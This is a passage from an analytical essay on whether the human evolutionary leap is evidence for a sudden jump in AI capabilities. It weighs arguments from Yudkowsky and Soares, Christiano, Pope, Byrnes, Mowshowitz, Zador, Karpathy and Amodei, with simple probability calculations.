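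The argument predicts the shape of the AI capabilities curve but is compatible with any timeline. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that nobody knows how far today's systems are from the thresholds they have in mind. A model three or four times larger might be enough to cross them, or an entirely different architecture might be needed.

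The view is also hard to test. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, nobody could have told from looking at primate brains which kind would one day build spacecraft. On this view, we should expect a long run of steady progress before a jump. Soares admits that doubters will probably keep doubting until it is too late, though he says that a better understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a jump, could change his mind. Steady progress should still count as some evidence against a jump, but a forecaster who never says how likely a jump is in a given year never has to adjust for it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a jump is as likely as not, and that if one is coming it has a 10% chance of happening each year. After five years without one, the probability that it is coming should fall from 50% to 37%.

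### What caused the human leap

How well the human case can guide a forecast depends on what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that selection could add only a few bits of information to the hominid genome per generation. At five bits per generation, the roughly 240,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would have added 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes. Much of that must have gone to immune systems, skin and legs, so the inherited part of the mental difference between a physicist and a chimpanzee would take up even less space.

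Brain anatomy also suggests that the change was modest. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the resulting liquid. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's. In primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to brain size, and the human count is about what one would expect for a primate brain as large as ours. She therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. The total count isn't all that matters, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The count also doesn't rule out small changes in wiring, such as ones that made language possible.

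If tripling the size of a primate brain was enough to cause the leap, AI forecasters should worry, because developers have often more than tripled the size of their models from one generation to the next. But humans had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they built cities. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the leap to culture instead. He argues that people without the knowledge passed down from earlier generations are not much more capable than other apes. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people also ate, but didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. Henrich also cites tests in which children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems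 of space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning a solution by watching somebody.

Toddlers may be the wrong people to test, because adults solve such problems much more easily than any chimpanzee. But adults have had decades of other people's knowledge, so testing them wouldn't separate brains from culture either. The two causes also reinforced each other. Cooking is a cultural invention, and it freed energy that the body could use for a larger brain. People now have small guts that depend on cooked food, but small guts did not cause cooking. Similarly, children are now exceptionally good at learning from others, but that doesn't show that this ability came first.

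A forecaster who attributes the leap to scale should expect that another increase in size could bring another leap. Attributing it to culture allows two different forecasts. Language models are trained on a large share of everything people have written, so they may already have had the benefit that culture gave to humans. Or the comparable leap may come later, when AI systems start to build up their own body of knowledge.

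### What selection was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a separate objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology or science. A chimpanzee's success in leaving offspring depends on finding food, avoiding injury and managing its relations with other chimpanzees, and the potential to be an engineer hardly helps. It is unsurprising, then, if a few simple changes that selection had never favored would make a chimpanzee enormously better at engineering. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees are selected to do, but by a much smaller margin.

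When circumstances changed and learning from others became advantageous, selection began to favour an ability it had barely favoured for hundreds of millions of years, and that ability improved quickly. Selection also acts mostly through advantages to individuals. Teaching and invention help the whole group, so the individual who teaches or invents gets only a small part of the benefit.

Developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful. If a simple change would make a model much better at science, somebody is probably already looking for it, and they will find smaller improvements first. Christiano concludes that the usefulness of AI should grow fairly smoothly, even if abilities that nobody is trying to improve sometimes improve suddenly.

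This seems to me the best reason to doubt that the human leap will happen again, because it doesn't depend on any particular account of how culture began.

This argument has two weak points. First, developers can only improve what they can measure, so an ability that no test captures could go unnoticed, as engineering ability did in apes. Second, a system's usefulness can rise suddenly even when its skill improves gradually. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 50-step job without an error about 8% of the time, but at 99% per step it will do so about 60% of the time.

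### Lifetimes thrown away

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest with his essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He accepts that culture caused a sudden leap in humans, but argues that the leap happened because evolution had wasted nearly everything that animals learned, which AI developers don't do.

Pope points out that in most species, what a generation learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight shift in the mix of genes remains. He estimates the loss by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one made by selection. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that still leaves about 120,000 updates for each one made by selection, so culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

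Pope treats an update in a brain as worth at least as much as an update by selection. This is debatable, because most of what a person learns is about their own neighborhood and relatives, and because selection can act on many genes at once. But even if one generation of selection were worth a thousand brain updates, culture would still be more than a hundred times faster than selection, so his conclusion would hold.

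On this account, the human leap happened because culture let people pass on some of what they learned, not because brains suddenly became much better at learning. Brains had always learned far faster than selection could, and larger brains brought steady improvements before and after the leap. To repeat the leap, a developer would have to train millions of small models from scratch for billions of steps each, delete them all, and then slightly change the design.

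Developers instead put most of the computation into one large run and use small models to choose its settings. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the work of tuning GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run, let alone billions of times more.

Developers usually start each new model from random weights, which discards the previous model's training. But each model uses much more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used a tenth, plus a hundredth, plus a thousandth and so on, or about 11% as much as the newest. If the factor is only three, they used half as much. Reusing all the earlier training would save a useful amount of computation, but the benefit would be far smaller than what people gained from culture.

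Pope also has some experimental evidence. A method called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning deliberately copies evolution's two levels. An outer loop searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly, and an inner loop does the learning. By Pope's account, the inner loop took 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. A later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, removed almost all of the inner loop, or even the whole loop, and got about the same performance, because the outer loop had already found features that suited the new tasks. This counts against the idea that a large inner loop is an efficient way to gain ability. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because the new tasks in such experiments closely resemble the old ones, so an inner learner has little to discover.

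Pope still thinks that AI progress could become very fast. AI systems might do AI research, and progress would speed up around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out their own training data. To improve at bioengineering, for example, an AI could run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly produce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be narrower. People became capable in so many fields because science kept giving each generation new fields to study, and he thinks an AI would likewise need new data for each new domain.

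### Did culture only fix a leak?

Pope's arithmetic proves slightly too much, because it also applies to other animals that pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults. By the same calculation, a species that preserved only a millionth of what its members learned would outpace selection more than a thousandfold. Yet chimpanzees have been cracking nuts for thousands of years without building anything more complicated, so passing on some knowledge was evidently not enough to produce such rapid progress.

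A small improvement in teaching or memory may have been what was missing, since in a simple model it can turn a permanent standstill into permanent growth. Suppose that each generation keeps 90% of the knowledge it inherits, adds new ideas equal to 5% of it, and makes a small, fixed number of discoveries from scratch. Without those discoveries, the stock would shrink by 5% each generation, so it settles at 20 times what one generation discovers from scratch. If teaching improves a little and people keep 96%, the stock grows by 1% each generation even without those discoveries, which doubles it in about 70 generations.

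This supports Pope's claim that brains themselves changed smoothly. But it also supports those who expect a jump, since someone who measured only the ability to teach would have seen no warning. Pope attributes the leap to learning that had been going to waste, while in the model it comes from crossing a threshold beyond which knowledge builds on itself. AI could still have such a threshold ahead of it even if its learning isn't being wasted.

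Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, similarly says that cultural progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and build on those without limit. Pope explains why language models are good at taking in and passing on ideas, but says little about selecting them and building on them. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data.

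Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, can also improve without human examples, because the rules of chess determine who won. Software can similarly check formal proofs in mathematics. Running a business or choosing a military strategy has no such automatic check, so people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which itself improves with practice. He therefore rejects Pope's suggestion that an AI's progress would depend on how fast it could gather new data. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of experiments, and many discoveries can still be made from published data that nobody has analysed properly.

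In January 2025 Byrnes judged that no publicly available model combined all three to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake during a conversation, but could not remove the mistaken belief from its weights. He knew this judgement might soon be out of date. He expects some future system to combine all three in every field, and thinks the change will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

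Byrnes also denies that the human leap was a one-time fix. He thinks a visitor to the Earth 100,000 years from now would be even more surprised by the changes since today than we are by the changes since the Stone Age. This is a guess, but it fits history better than a one-time fix does, because progress kept accelerating long after people had language and teachers.

One point in Pope's favor is that AI doesn't have to acquire these abilities alone. People can select the good ideas a model proposes and put them into the next model's training data, so people and models together already accumulate knowledge. Early humans had no more advanced species to supply what they lacked. An AI that could do the selecting by itself would replace a slow part of a process that already works. The size of the resulting jump would depend on how much human selection slows that process down.

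### Is the leap still evidence?

Pope's broadest claim is that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop mentioning evolution when we forecast the speed of AI progress. He compares evolution to a car company run by mad clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but that is no evidence about the safety of other manufacturers' cars.

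The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this misuses evidence. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) argues that if civilisation had instead developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, it would be strange not to take that as a sign that AI will also develop gradually. If a gradual history would have made a jump less likely, our actual history must make one more likely, at least slightly. He adds that if the clowns had also built the best cars in the world and dominated the market, we could learn something useful about car companies from their choice of hubcaps.

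Each of them is right about a different case. Someone who was certain that Pope has found the cause of the leap, and that AI lacks it, could ignore the leap, but nobody should be certain of both. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that both are true, and in that case gives a sudden jump in AI a 10% chance. If either is false, she suspects that powerful learners tend to make such jumps, and gives one a 50% chance. Her overall estimate is 18%, nearly double the 10% she would give if she had no doubts about Pope. So evolution is still evidence, but its weight depends almost entirely on how well we understand one event in prehistory, which we don't understand very well.

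Mowshowitz also questions the standard Pope sets. Pope says a developer could repeat the human leap only by deliberately building an obvious inner learner, giving it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer optimiser, and leaving it unsupervised. Mowshowitz asks why the figure has to be in the billions, since an inner learner could outrun training if it were merely better at whatever matters. He adds that it makes no difference whether anyone built it on purpose.

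Mowshowitz then uses Pope's own forecasts, of AI that does AI research and AI that seeks out training data, to argue against him. He likens the first to people working out how to teach other people and the second to people writing books for their children, the processes by which, on Pope's account, humans made their leap. If many copies of AI researchers with human ability could work at machine speed, Mowshowitz sees no reason why progress shouldn't become orders of magnitude faster. He notes that farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so a stage that lasted only years would continue the sequence.

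The comparison with teaching is fair, but it changes the claim. Soares described a jump that could happen without the AI improving its own design, whereas Mowshowitz describes one that comes from automating research. How sudden Mowshowitz's jump would be depends on how much of the research AI can do and how much computing power the copies would need, and prehistory provides no evidence about either.

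A further reason for caution about the comparison comes from Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, who point out in *Deep Differences* that gradient descent learns far more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection adds to the genome in a thousand generations. A learner inside a network would have to outrun one of the fastest known ways of acquiring information, whereas human culture only had to outrun a process that gained a few bits every 20 years or so.

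### Long chains of thought and forgotten sessions

Pope wrote his essay before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer. After such models appeared in late 2024, a reader asked in the essay's comments whether they came close to meeting his conditions. In training, such a model works through a hard problem over many thousands of tokens, largely unsupervised, and the outer optimiser then makes one adjustment.

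Another commenter replied that the analogy fails in two places. Selection can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes, but training can adjust the weights according to what the chain of thought contains. And unlike a newborn, a model doesn't start from nothing on each new chain. The chains are also much shorter than the comparison requires. If we crudely count each token as one update, a chain of 100,000 tokens has less than a ten-thousandth of Pope's 1.2 billion. The reader was still partly right, because a score for the final answer gives very little information about so much reasoning. In that respect, reinforcement learning is more like natural selection than pretraining is.

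The waste Pope describes may be easier to find after training, when a model loses what a user teaches it in a session unless somebody saves it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the models of 2024 to people with a form of amnesia who remember their past up to a certain date but not yesterday's conversation. As with animals, each learner disappears along with what it learned, and its successor starts from the same point.

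| | Learning steps by one learner | What the outer optimiser receives | What the next learner starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's life | Up to about a billion | The number of its offspring | Genes, and a little learned behaviour |
| A human life to age 20 | About 1.2 billion | The number of offspring | Genes and culture |
| A long chain of thought in training | Perhaps 100,000 | A score, which adjusts the probability of each token | The adjusted weights |
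| A long session with a user | Perhaps a million | Nothing, unless developers train on the transcript | The same weights, and any saved notes |

The losses add up across users. Suppose people put 15 trillion tokens a day through a popular model, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. In a year, the model would process 365 times as many tokens as it was trained on and learn nothing lasting from them. If developers could preserve one part in 10,000 of those tokens, the share that Pope assumes for culture, they would gain about 550 billion tokens, or less than 4% of the original training data. The same share made human progress 100,000 times faster. The model would gain less because gradient descent has already stored a great deal in its weights, whereas selection had stored very little in the genome.

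However, the number of tokens doesn't measure how valuable they are. Most sessions contain little that the model didn't already know, and thousands of users teach it the same things. A few might contain a discovery, which can be worth more than a great deal of ordinary text if later work builds on it. Forgotten sessions therefore recreate the kind of waste that Pope describes, though apparently not on the same scale. The danger of a sudden gain depends less on how much learning is lost than on whether later learning would build on what is saved.

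Developers can also recover the loss in stages, by letting a model keep notes between sessions or by training its successor on transcripts. Notes help as a diary helps someone with amnesia, who has to reread it every morning and gains facts from it more easily than skills. Byrnes likewise thinks a model can learn far less within its context than through changes to its weights. Gradual repairs would make a jump less likely, but in the simple model of culture above, a gradual improvement in memory was enough to cross the threshold. The sign to watch for would be a system that keeps getting better at unfamiliar problems by building on its own saved work, without people deciding what is worth saving.

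## The view that AI is engineered, so evolution is the wrong comparison

According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, Pope argues that AI development doesn't repeat evolution's waste, because he sees training as more like one continuous lifetime. Steven Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm of a human-level AI themselves, much as they design engines, so its development would have no counterpart to evolution's search by natural selection.

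### Three ingredients

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes first grants that gradient descent shapes a network much as selection shapes a brain. He thinks extending this parallel to AGI, as people are tempted to do, requires three things to be true at once.

The comparison with evolution assumes three things. First, people write an outer optimiser, which then searches automatically for an inner algorithm. Second, the outer optimiser does most of the design work, rather than just adjusting a few settings in a program that people wrote and understand. The engineers would not understand how the inner algorithm works. It might, for instance, plan by searching through a tree of possible moves without their knowing. Third, the inner algorithm is the whole AI, so it can answer a hard question while the outer optimiser is switched off. People likewise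 answer hard questions within their own lifetimes, without further evolution.

Byrnes argues only that AGI won't have all three ingredients, and he accepts that it could have two. Engineers might design a learner and let a search choose its number of layers and its learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. That system would lack the second ingredient. Or the AI might keep adjusting its weights as it works, in which case it would lack the third. He considers both likely.

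He prefers to compare the genome to code and a lifetime to training. One reader suggested bringing evolution back into the comparison, with code libraries competing as genomes do. This is harmless, but engineers usually have a reason for changing a line of code, so how long natural selection took would still be a poor guide to how long their research will take.

Byrnes thinks that much of the human brain runs one general learning algorithm and that a separate part calculates the rewards, though which parts learn from scratch is disputed. For the kind of AI he has in mind, engineers could work out something like that algorithm and add their own rewards, since an AI doesn't need to regulate a heartbeat or fear spiders. He thinks this is much more likely than a search that finds the algorithm and the rewards together, as a black box with the two mixed together.

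### Wings, robots and learning algorithms

His first evidence is the history of engineering. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, built things and tested them, rather than running thousands of generations of simulated body plans and keeping the best fliers. The Wright brothers also borrowed ideas from soaring birds. Researchers trying to imitate photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in one spot of a system they designed.

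A commenter objected that machine learning differs from aviation and robotics because it already relies on enormous automated searches, and its models have improved greatly with little change to the outer optimiser. Byrnes conceded that roboticists would probably never think of evolving a wing, even if that were the best method, whereas AI researchers would. But he pointed out that outer optimisers had changed too, with inventions such as the transformer. Given his concession, his examples from aviation and robotics are weak evidence about what an AI laboratory will do.

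Byrnes wrote in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that none had come from a search over possible algorithms. As a counterexample, another commenter cited an evolutionary search that Co-Reyes and colleagues ran that year, which arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method of learning from the gap between successive predictions. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied one missing formula for a program that people had otherwise written themselves, probably in thousands of lines of code. By his count, the formula held at most 104 bits, or 13 bytes. The researchers had also made sure in advance that temporal-difference learning was among the formulas the search could find.

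Researchers have kept trying to automate more of this work. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) attributes networks' loss of old skills as they gain new ones to the learning algorithm, and uses training to search for a better algorithm. Byrnes still maintained in 2026 that even ambitious searches of this type have a search space of only about 100 bits, far less information than the code of a complete learning algorithm contains.

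### When a search is worth its cost

Byrnes argues that gradient descent is a good way to produce a program that labels photographs but a bad way to produce a learning algorithm. Automated search works well, he says, when the product takes little computation to run and is too complicated for people to write. A program that labels photographs takes about a thousandth of a second per image, and it has to capture the shapes and colours of trucks and everything else. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer before anyone can tell whether it is any good. He also thinks its principles are fairly simple, such as that things seen before will probably turn up again and that the parts of an object tend to be close together.

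A million trials run one after another take about 17 minutes if each lasts a thousandth of a second, but 19,000 years if each lasts a week. Running the week-long trials on a thousand machines at once would still take 19 years. Evolution could rely on slow trials because it ran huge numbers of lifetimes side by side for hundreds of millions of years.

The claim that learning algorithms are simple is less secure. One critic of a draft noted that the human cortex has hundreds of distinct regions, and expected training to produce a similar division of labour inside a network without anyone planning it. Byrnes said he didn't really know how much information it takes to specify such regions, but guessed hundreds of bits, or perhaps a few thousand, but not millions. Engineers could get that much from anatomy papers, trial and error, and some automated tuning. If the figure is in the millions, they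 would probably have to leave most of the design to a search, and the comparison with evolution would look much better.

### Five ways to come to understand the world

An AGI would have to understand subjects that were new to it, and perhaps to everyone, by forming new concepts and building further concepts on them. Byrnes distinguishes five cases by what builds the concepts and what it starts from.

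| Case | What builds new understanding | What it starts from | Byrnes's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outer optimiser and inner algorithm together, even during use | No knowledge | Very plausible; people learn this way within a lifetime |
| 2 | The inner learner alone | No knowledge, and each new version starts again | How evolution produced the brain; too slow for developers |
| 3 | The inner learner alone | Knowledge carried over from the previous version | Requires a largely human design |
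| 4 | The inner learner alone | Knowledge that people put in directly | Requires a largely human design |
| 5 | The inner learner alone | Knowledge that the outer optimiser found | Possible but unlikely |

In the first case, a student has learned that demand falls when prices rise, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from a minimum wage. To reconcile the two, she has to revise her beliefs about labour markets. She does this in the same way whether she is studying for an exam or advising a government, and what she works out in the first five minutes changes how she thinks in the next five. An AI of this kind would learn during training and on the job through a single process. It lacks the third ingredient, because the outer optimiser takes part in every hard answer.

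To copy what evolution did, developers would have to restart the learner from scratch after every change to its design. Byrnes thinks that each trial of an early AGI would take at least weeks or months. A few dozen such trials can't provide enough information to design a learning algorithm. Any programmer running them would also look at the results, form a theory of what went wrong and rewrite the code, which is ordinary engineering.

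Developers could save time by carrying knowledge over from one version to the next, or by writing some of it in. Byrnes argues that they could do this only if they knew where and in what form the system stores its knowledge, which would mean they had designed much of the system. One commenter suggested that a search could copy chunks of a trained network into its successor and use trial and error to find which chunks to keep. Byrnes thought such a search would be expensive and prone to error, since it would sometimes copy part of the learning algorithm as if it were knowledge and so preserve its faults.

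The remaining case is an outer optimiser that produces both a great deal of knowledge and an inner learner able to extend it without limit. Byrnes calls this the weakest link in his argument about the five cases, and says the evolution analogy could plausibly hold if it happened. He doubts it will for two reasons. First, knowledge gets in the way of training a network to learn. If developers give a network a biology textbook and a quiz, it can pass by learning from the book or by already knowing biology, and the more it knows, the less it gains from learning. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold that much knowledge. Second, developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, first with gradient descent, which stores what it learns in the weights, and again with an unknown method inside the network, which stores what it learns in activations, the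 temporary values a network computes as it reads. He expects them to leave gradient descent running instead, because that is easier.

The problem with the textbook seems the less serious of the two. Developers can use material that no network could know beforehand, such as private documents or invented rules. Even in an ordinary novel, page 300 is easier to predict after learning the characters' names on page 1. Ku and colleagues found that small transformers came to rely on the prompt when the task kept changing. This shows that training can reward learning, but not that the learning can continue without limit.

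### The running cost of a black box

Byrnes thinks that even if a search found a suitable learner, it would run more slowly than one written by programmers, perhaps by orders of magnitude. A chip carries out nearly the same sequence of operations for any two networks of the same design, even if one predicts English and the other predicts pixels, and only the numbers differ. A program that sorts a list and one that analyses sound waves use the chip in quite different ways, because programmers wrote them separately and a compiler, the software that translates code into a chip's instructions, fitted each to the hardware. If the learner needs to look something up in a memory and the engineers didn't realise this, the network has to imitate a memory by multiplying large tables of numbers, even though the chip has a fast memory. Byrnes expects an AGI to need several parts that calculate in different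 ways, as AlphaStar did, so he thinks any single method would suit some of them badly.

A critic replied that developers can choose a network design that suits their chips and let training find what works best within it. He expected the penalty to be well under a factor of ten for almost any algorithm that people care about. Neither he nor Alexander measured it. If the cost of computation halves every two and a half years, as Alexander assumed, a factor of ten takes about eight years to overcome and a factor of a thousand takes about 25, so the disagreement matters for timelines. It matters less for language models that can write and run ordinary programs, since they can sort a list with a sorting program instead of by multiplying tables of numbers.

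### The exception that training found

Language models are the hardest test of Byrnes's history, because gradient descent, rather than a programmer, produced their ability to learn from a prompt. He had described a learning algorithm as something that can read a book and then understand the subject better, and a commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could already do this with a thousand-word article. Byrnes added a note to the post conceding that the trained GPT-3 is in a sense a learning algorithm, and that an automated search developed it. But he didn't count it as a counterexample, because he doubted that this type of learning alone could be enough for AGI.

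Byrnes distinguishes between combining old ideas and building new ones. Someone who has never seen or imagined a banana hat can picture one at once, and knows roughly what it would weigh, because they already understand bananas and hats. Nobody can learn linear algebra that way, because its concepts depend on one another in long chains. He thinks a learner has to store the early concepts in its synapses or weights before it can understand the later ones.

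Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, develops this with a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put several textbooks on the subject into its prompt. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't solve problems that go beyond the books. For each token it writes, a model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and later layers can't send their results back to earlier ones. To understand eigenvectors, the model would first have to understand matrices and their multiplication, all within that one pass. On the next token it would start again with the same weights, unchanged by the books. By contrast, a student's brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

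In the discussion below the post, a critic answered that models can send results back, since each token they write becomes part of what they read next. A model might write itself an explanation that its early layers can absorb quickly, and reinforcement learning could reward it for writing good ones. Byrnes replied that such notes only make the textbook longer. The critic also doubted that automating AI research requires learning this deep, because statistics and machine learning already supply most of the concepts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* goes further and proposes training models to write and use memories, with a penalty for long ones, as a possible replacement for changing the weights.

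Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. It would be a better test than most, because his view is compatible with models succeeding at many other tasks. For example, he attributes the ability to do an eight-hour programming task to stored knowledge. He argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but then no result on familiar kinds of work could count against him. Reinforcement learning makes his view even harder to test, since it rewards models for reaching right answers rather than for copying people. Byrnes argues in one post that *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One reader of that post would say only that models get their basic concepts mostly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning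 then reshapes them to varying degrees.

Byrnes could still be right that evolution is the wrong comparison even if language models reached human level. He wrote in 2021 that if he had underestimated them, he would expect that what they had lacked was some way of updating their weights during use. Engineers would have written that update method, and training would still correspond to a lifetime. The strongest support for the comparison with evolution would be models with fixed weights learning whole new fields from their prompts and notes.

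### Why the argument gives no date

If engineers design the learner, they don't have to repeat evolution's search, so Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is irrelevant to how much computation they need. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10^22, a fiftieth of Cotra's unadjusted figure for one human life. Cotra had ruled out anything so low, but Byrnes's guess assumes a method that nobody has found.

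In a 2021 essay on birds, brains and aeroplanes, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that the brain's complexity and mystery are poor reasons to expect a long wait for AI. Birds are complicated and efficient, and in 1900 nobody fully understood how they flew. The Wright brothers still flew three years later, soon after engines had become powerful enough for their weight, in a machine that was far simpler than a bird and worse in most respects. If computing power is to AI what the engine was to flight, human-level AI could come soon after computing power becomes sufficient.

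But the Wrights also had to discover how to steer, and a good engine wouldn't have helped with that. If Byrnes is right that a gaming card is enough, the hardware for AI has been ready for years and the delay is due to a missing idea. He admits that inventions seldom go undiscovered for long when there is money to be made from them. Still, suitcases went without wheels for decades, and a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

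In 2025 Byrnes estimated that the new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, and added that nobody knows. He replies to the objection that five years is too short by noting that language models went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, and that deep learning as a whole was a backwater in 2012. If 25 years seems too long, he says, 2050 isn't far off for a hard problem. Decades of work on the cortex have produced dozens of contradictory theories and no simulation that does anything like what a cortex does.

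Byrnes also expects little warning. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks it would take at most about 30 person-years of work and two calendar years to surpass people in nearly every field. A long reply to the post disputes this, noting that a short guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the models took many years to develop. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm would also probably be inefficient, according to the reply. Companies would run them in large data centres and combine them with language models, so they would become useful well before the efficient version existed. This seems more likely, unless the algorithm is useless until it is nearly complete. Byrnes added a note in July 2026 that language models have needed so many improvements partly because they depend on huge amounts of data and computation, which a brain-like AI would not.

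Forecasters can extrapolate spending on chips or the size of training runs, but they can't use either to judge how close somebody is to a new idea. They can still include the chance of one in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives present methods a 40% chance of reaching human level within nine years and thinks that, if they don't, somebody has a 5% chance each year of finding an algorithm that does. Her total is then 62%. If Byrnes persuades her that present methods will never get there, it falls to 37%.

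## The view that evolution did for the brain what pretraining does for a model

Byrnes compares training to a lifetime, and by that comparison a language model learns very slowly, because it needs far more text than any child hears. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, explains why the comparison may be unfair. A child is born with much of what she would otherwise have to learn, because natural selection has already shaped her brain. A network starts from random weights, so its training has to make up for both evolution and childhood.

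### Supervised evolution

Zador starts from the number of labelled examples that networks needed at the time. One system that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million question-answer pairs. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for almost four months to get as many. Many researchers concluded that children must have some powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience, and tried to find it. Zador doubts that this is the whole explanation, because other animals have even less time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth and spiders are ready to hunt from the start, so neither can have learned much by any method.

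He also explains why selection would favour this. Suppose the young of one species perform at 98% of the adult level from birth, while those of a rival species start at 50% and need a month to learn the rest. If the adults end up equally good, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive that month and they breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better performance in the end. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

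Much of what an animal can do therefore comes from natural selection among its ancestors. A network inherits no abilities, so its training data have to supply both what an animal would inherit and what it would learn during its life. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as supervised learning, the usual term for training on labelled examples. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, but they also start from random weights, so the comparison with evolution applies to them too.

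If he is right, a model's need for more data than a child doesn't show whether its learning algorithm is worse than the child's or just as good. Nobody knows how much of our ancestors' experience ended up in the genome, which is far too small to specify each of the brain's connections.

Zador didn't expect larger versions of the networks of 2019 to reach the intelligence of a mouse or even a spider, and he noted that nobody could build a machine that loads a dishwasher. But he thought human intelligence might be only a small step beyond a mouse's. The neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, had its basic organisation by about 100 million years ago, while modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. He saw no evidence that human brains use any principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

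Language models have not followed that order. In 2019 Zador could say that neural networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Models now write and program far better than any four-year-old, though nobody first built a system that matches a mouse. One likely reason is that they learned from people's writing, so they could copy some of what people had worked out without repeating the evolutionary search that produced human brains. This would also explain why training them took so much less computation than Cotra attributes to evolution.

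### A decade or a few years

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, accepts much of this. In October 2025 he told Patel that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which shows how much evolution has built in. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, so they train networks to imitate documents from the internet, which also produces a system that already has a good deal of knowledge and skill. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", and he thinks AGI is about a decade away.

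Dario Amodei gave Patel a similar account in February 2026, but expected advanced AI much sooner. He placed both pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and what a person learns on the spot, because a language model starts almost blank. He gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years. The phrase refers to AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can do any work that people do at a computer.

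Karpathy's date of around 2035 is compatible with Amodei's 90%, so they disagree mainly about the next few years. They describe pretraining similarly, so the disagreement must come from what they think a model still needs afterwards. Neither thought existing models had continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use and retain what they learn.

Amodei thinks models may be able to do without it. They already know more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics, and he thinks this broad knowledge, together with what a model can pick up from its prompt, may be enough. A prompt of a million tokens holds as much as a person reads in days or weeks. He trusts breadth because of what happened with OpenAI's early models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet, and models began to do things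 nobody had taught them, such as using a list of examples to estimate roughly how house prices depend on size.

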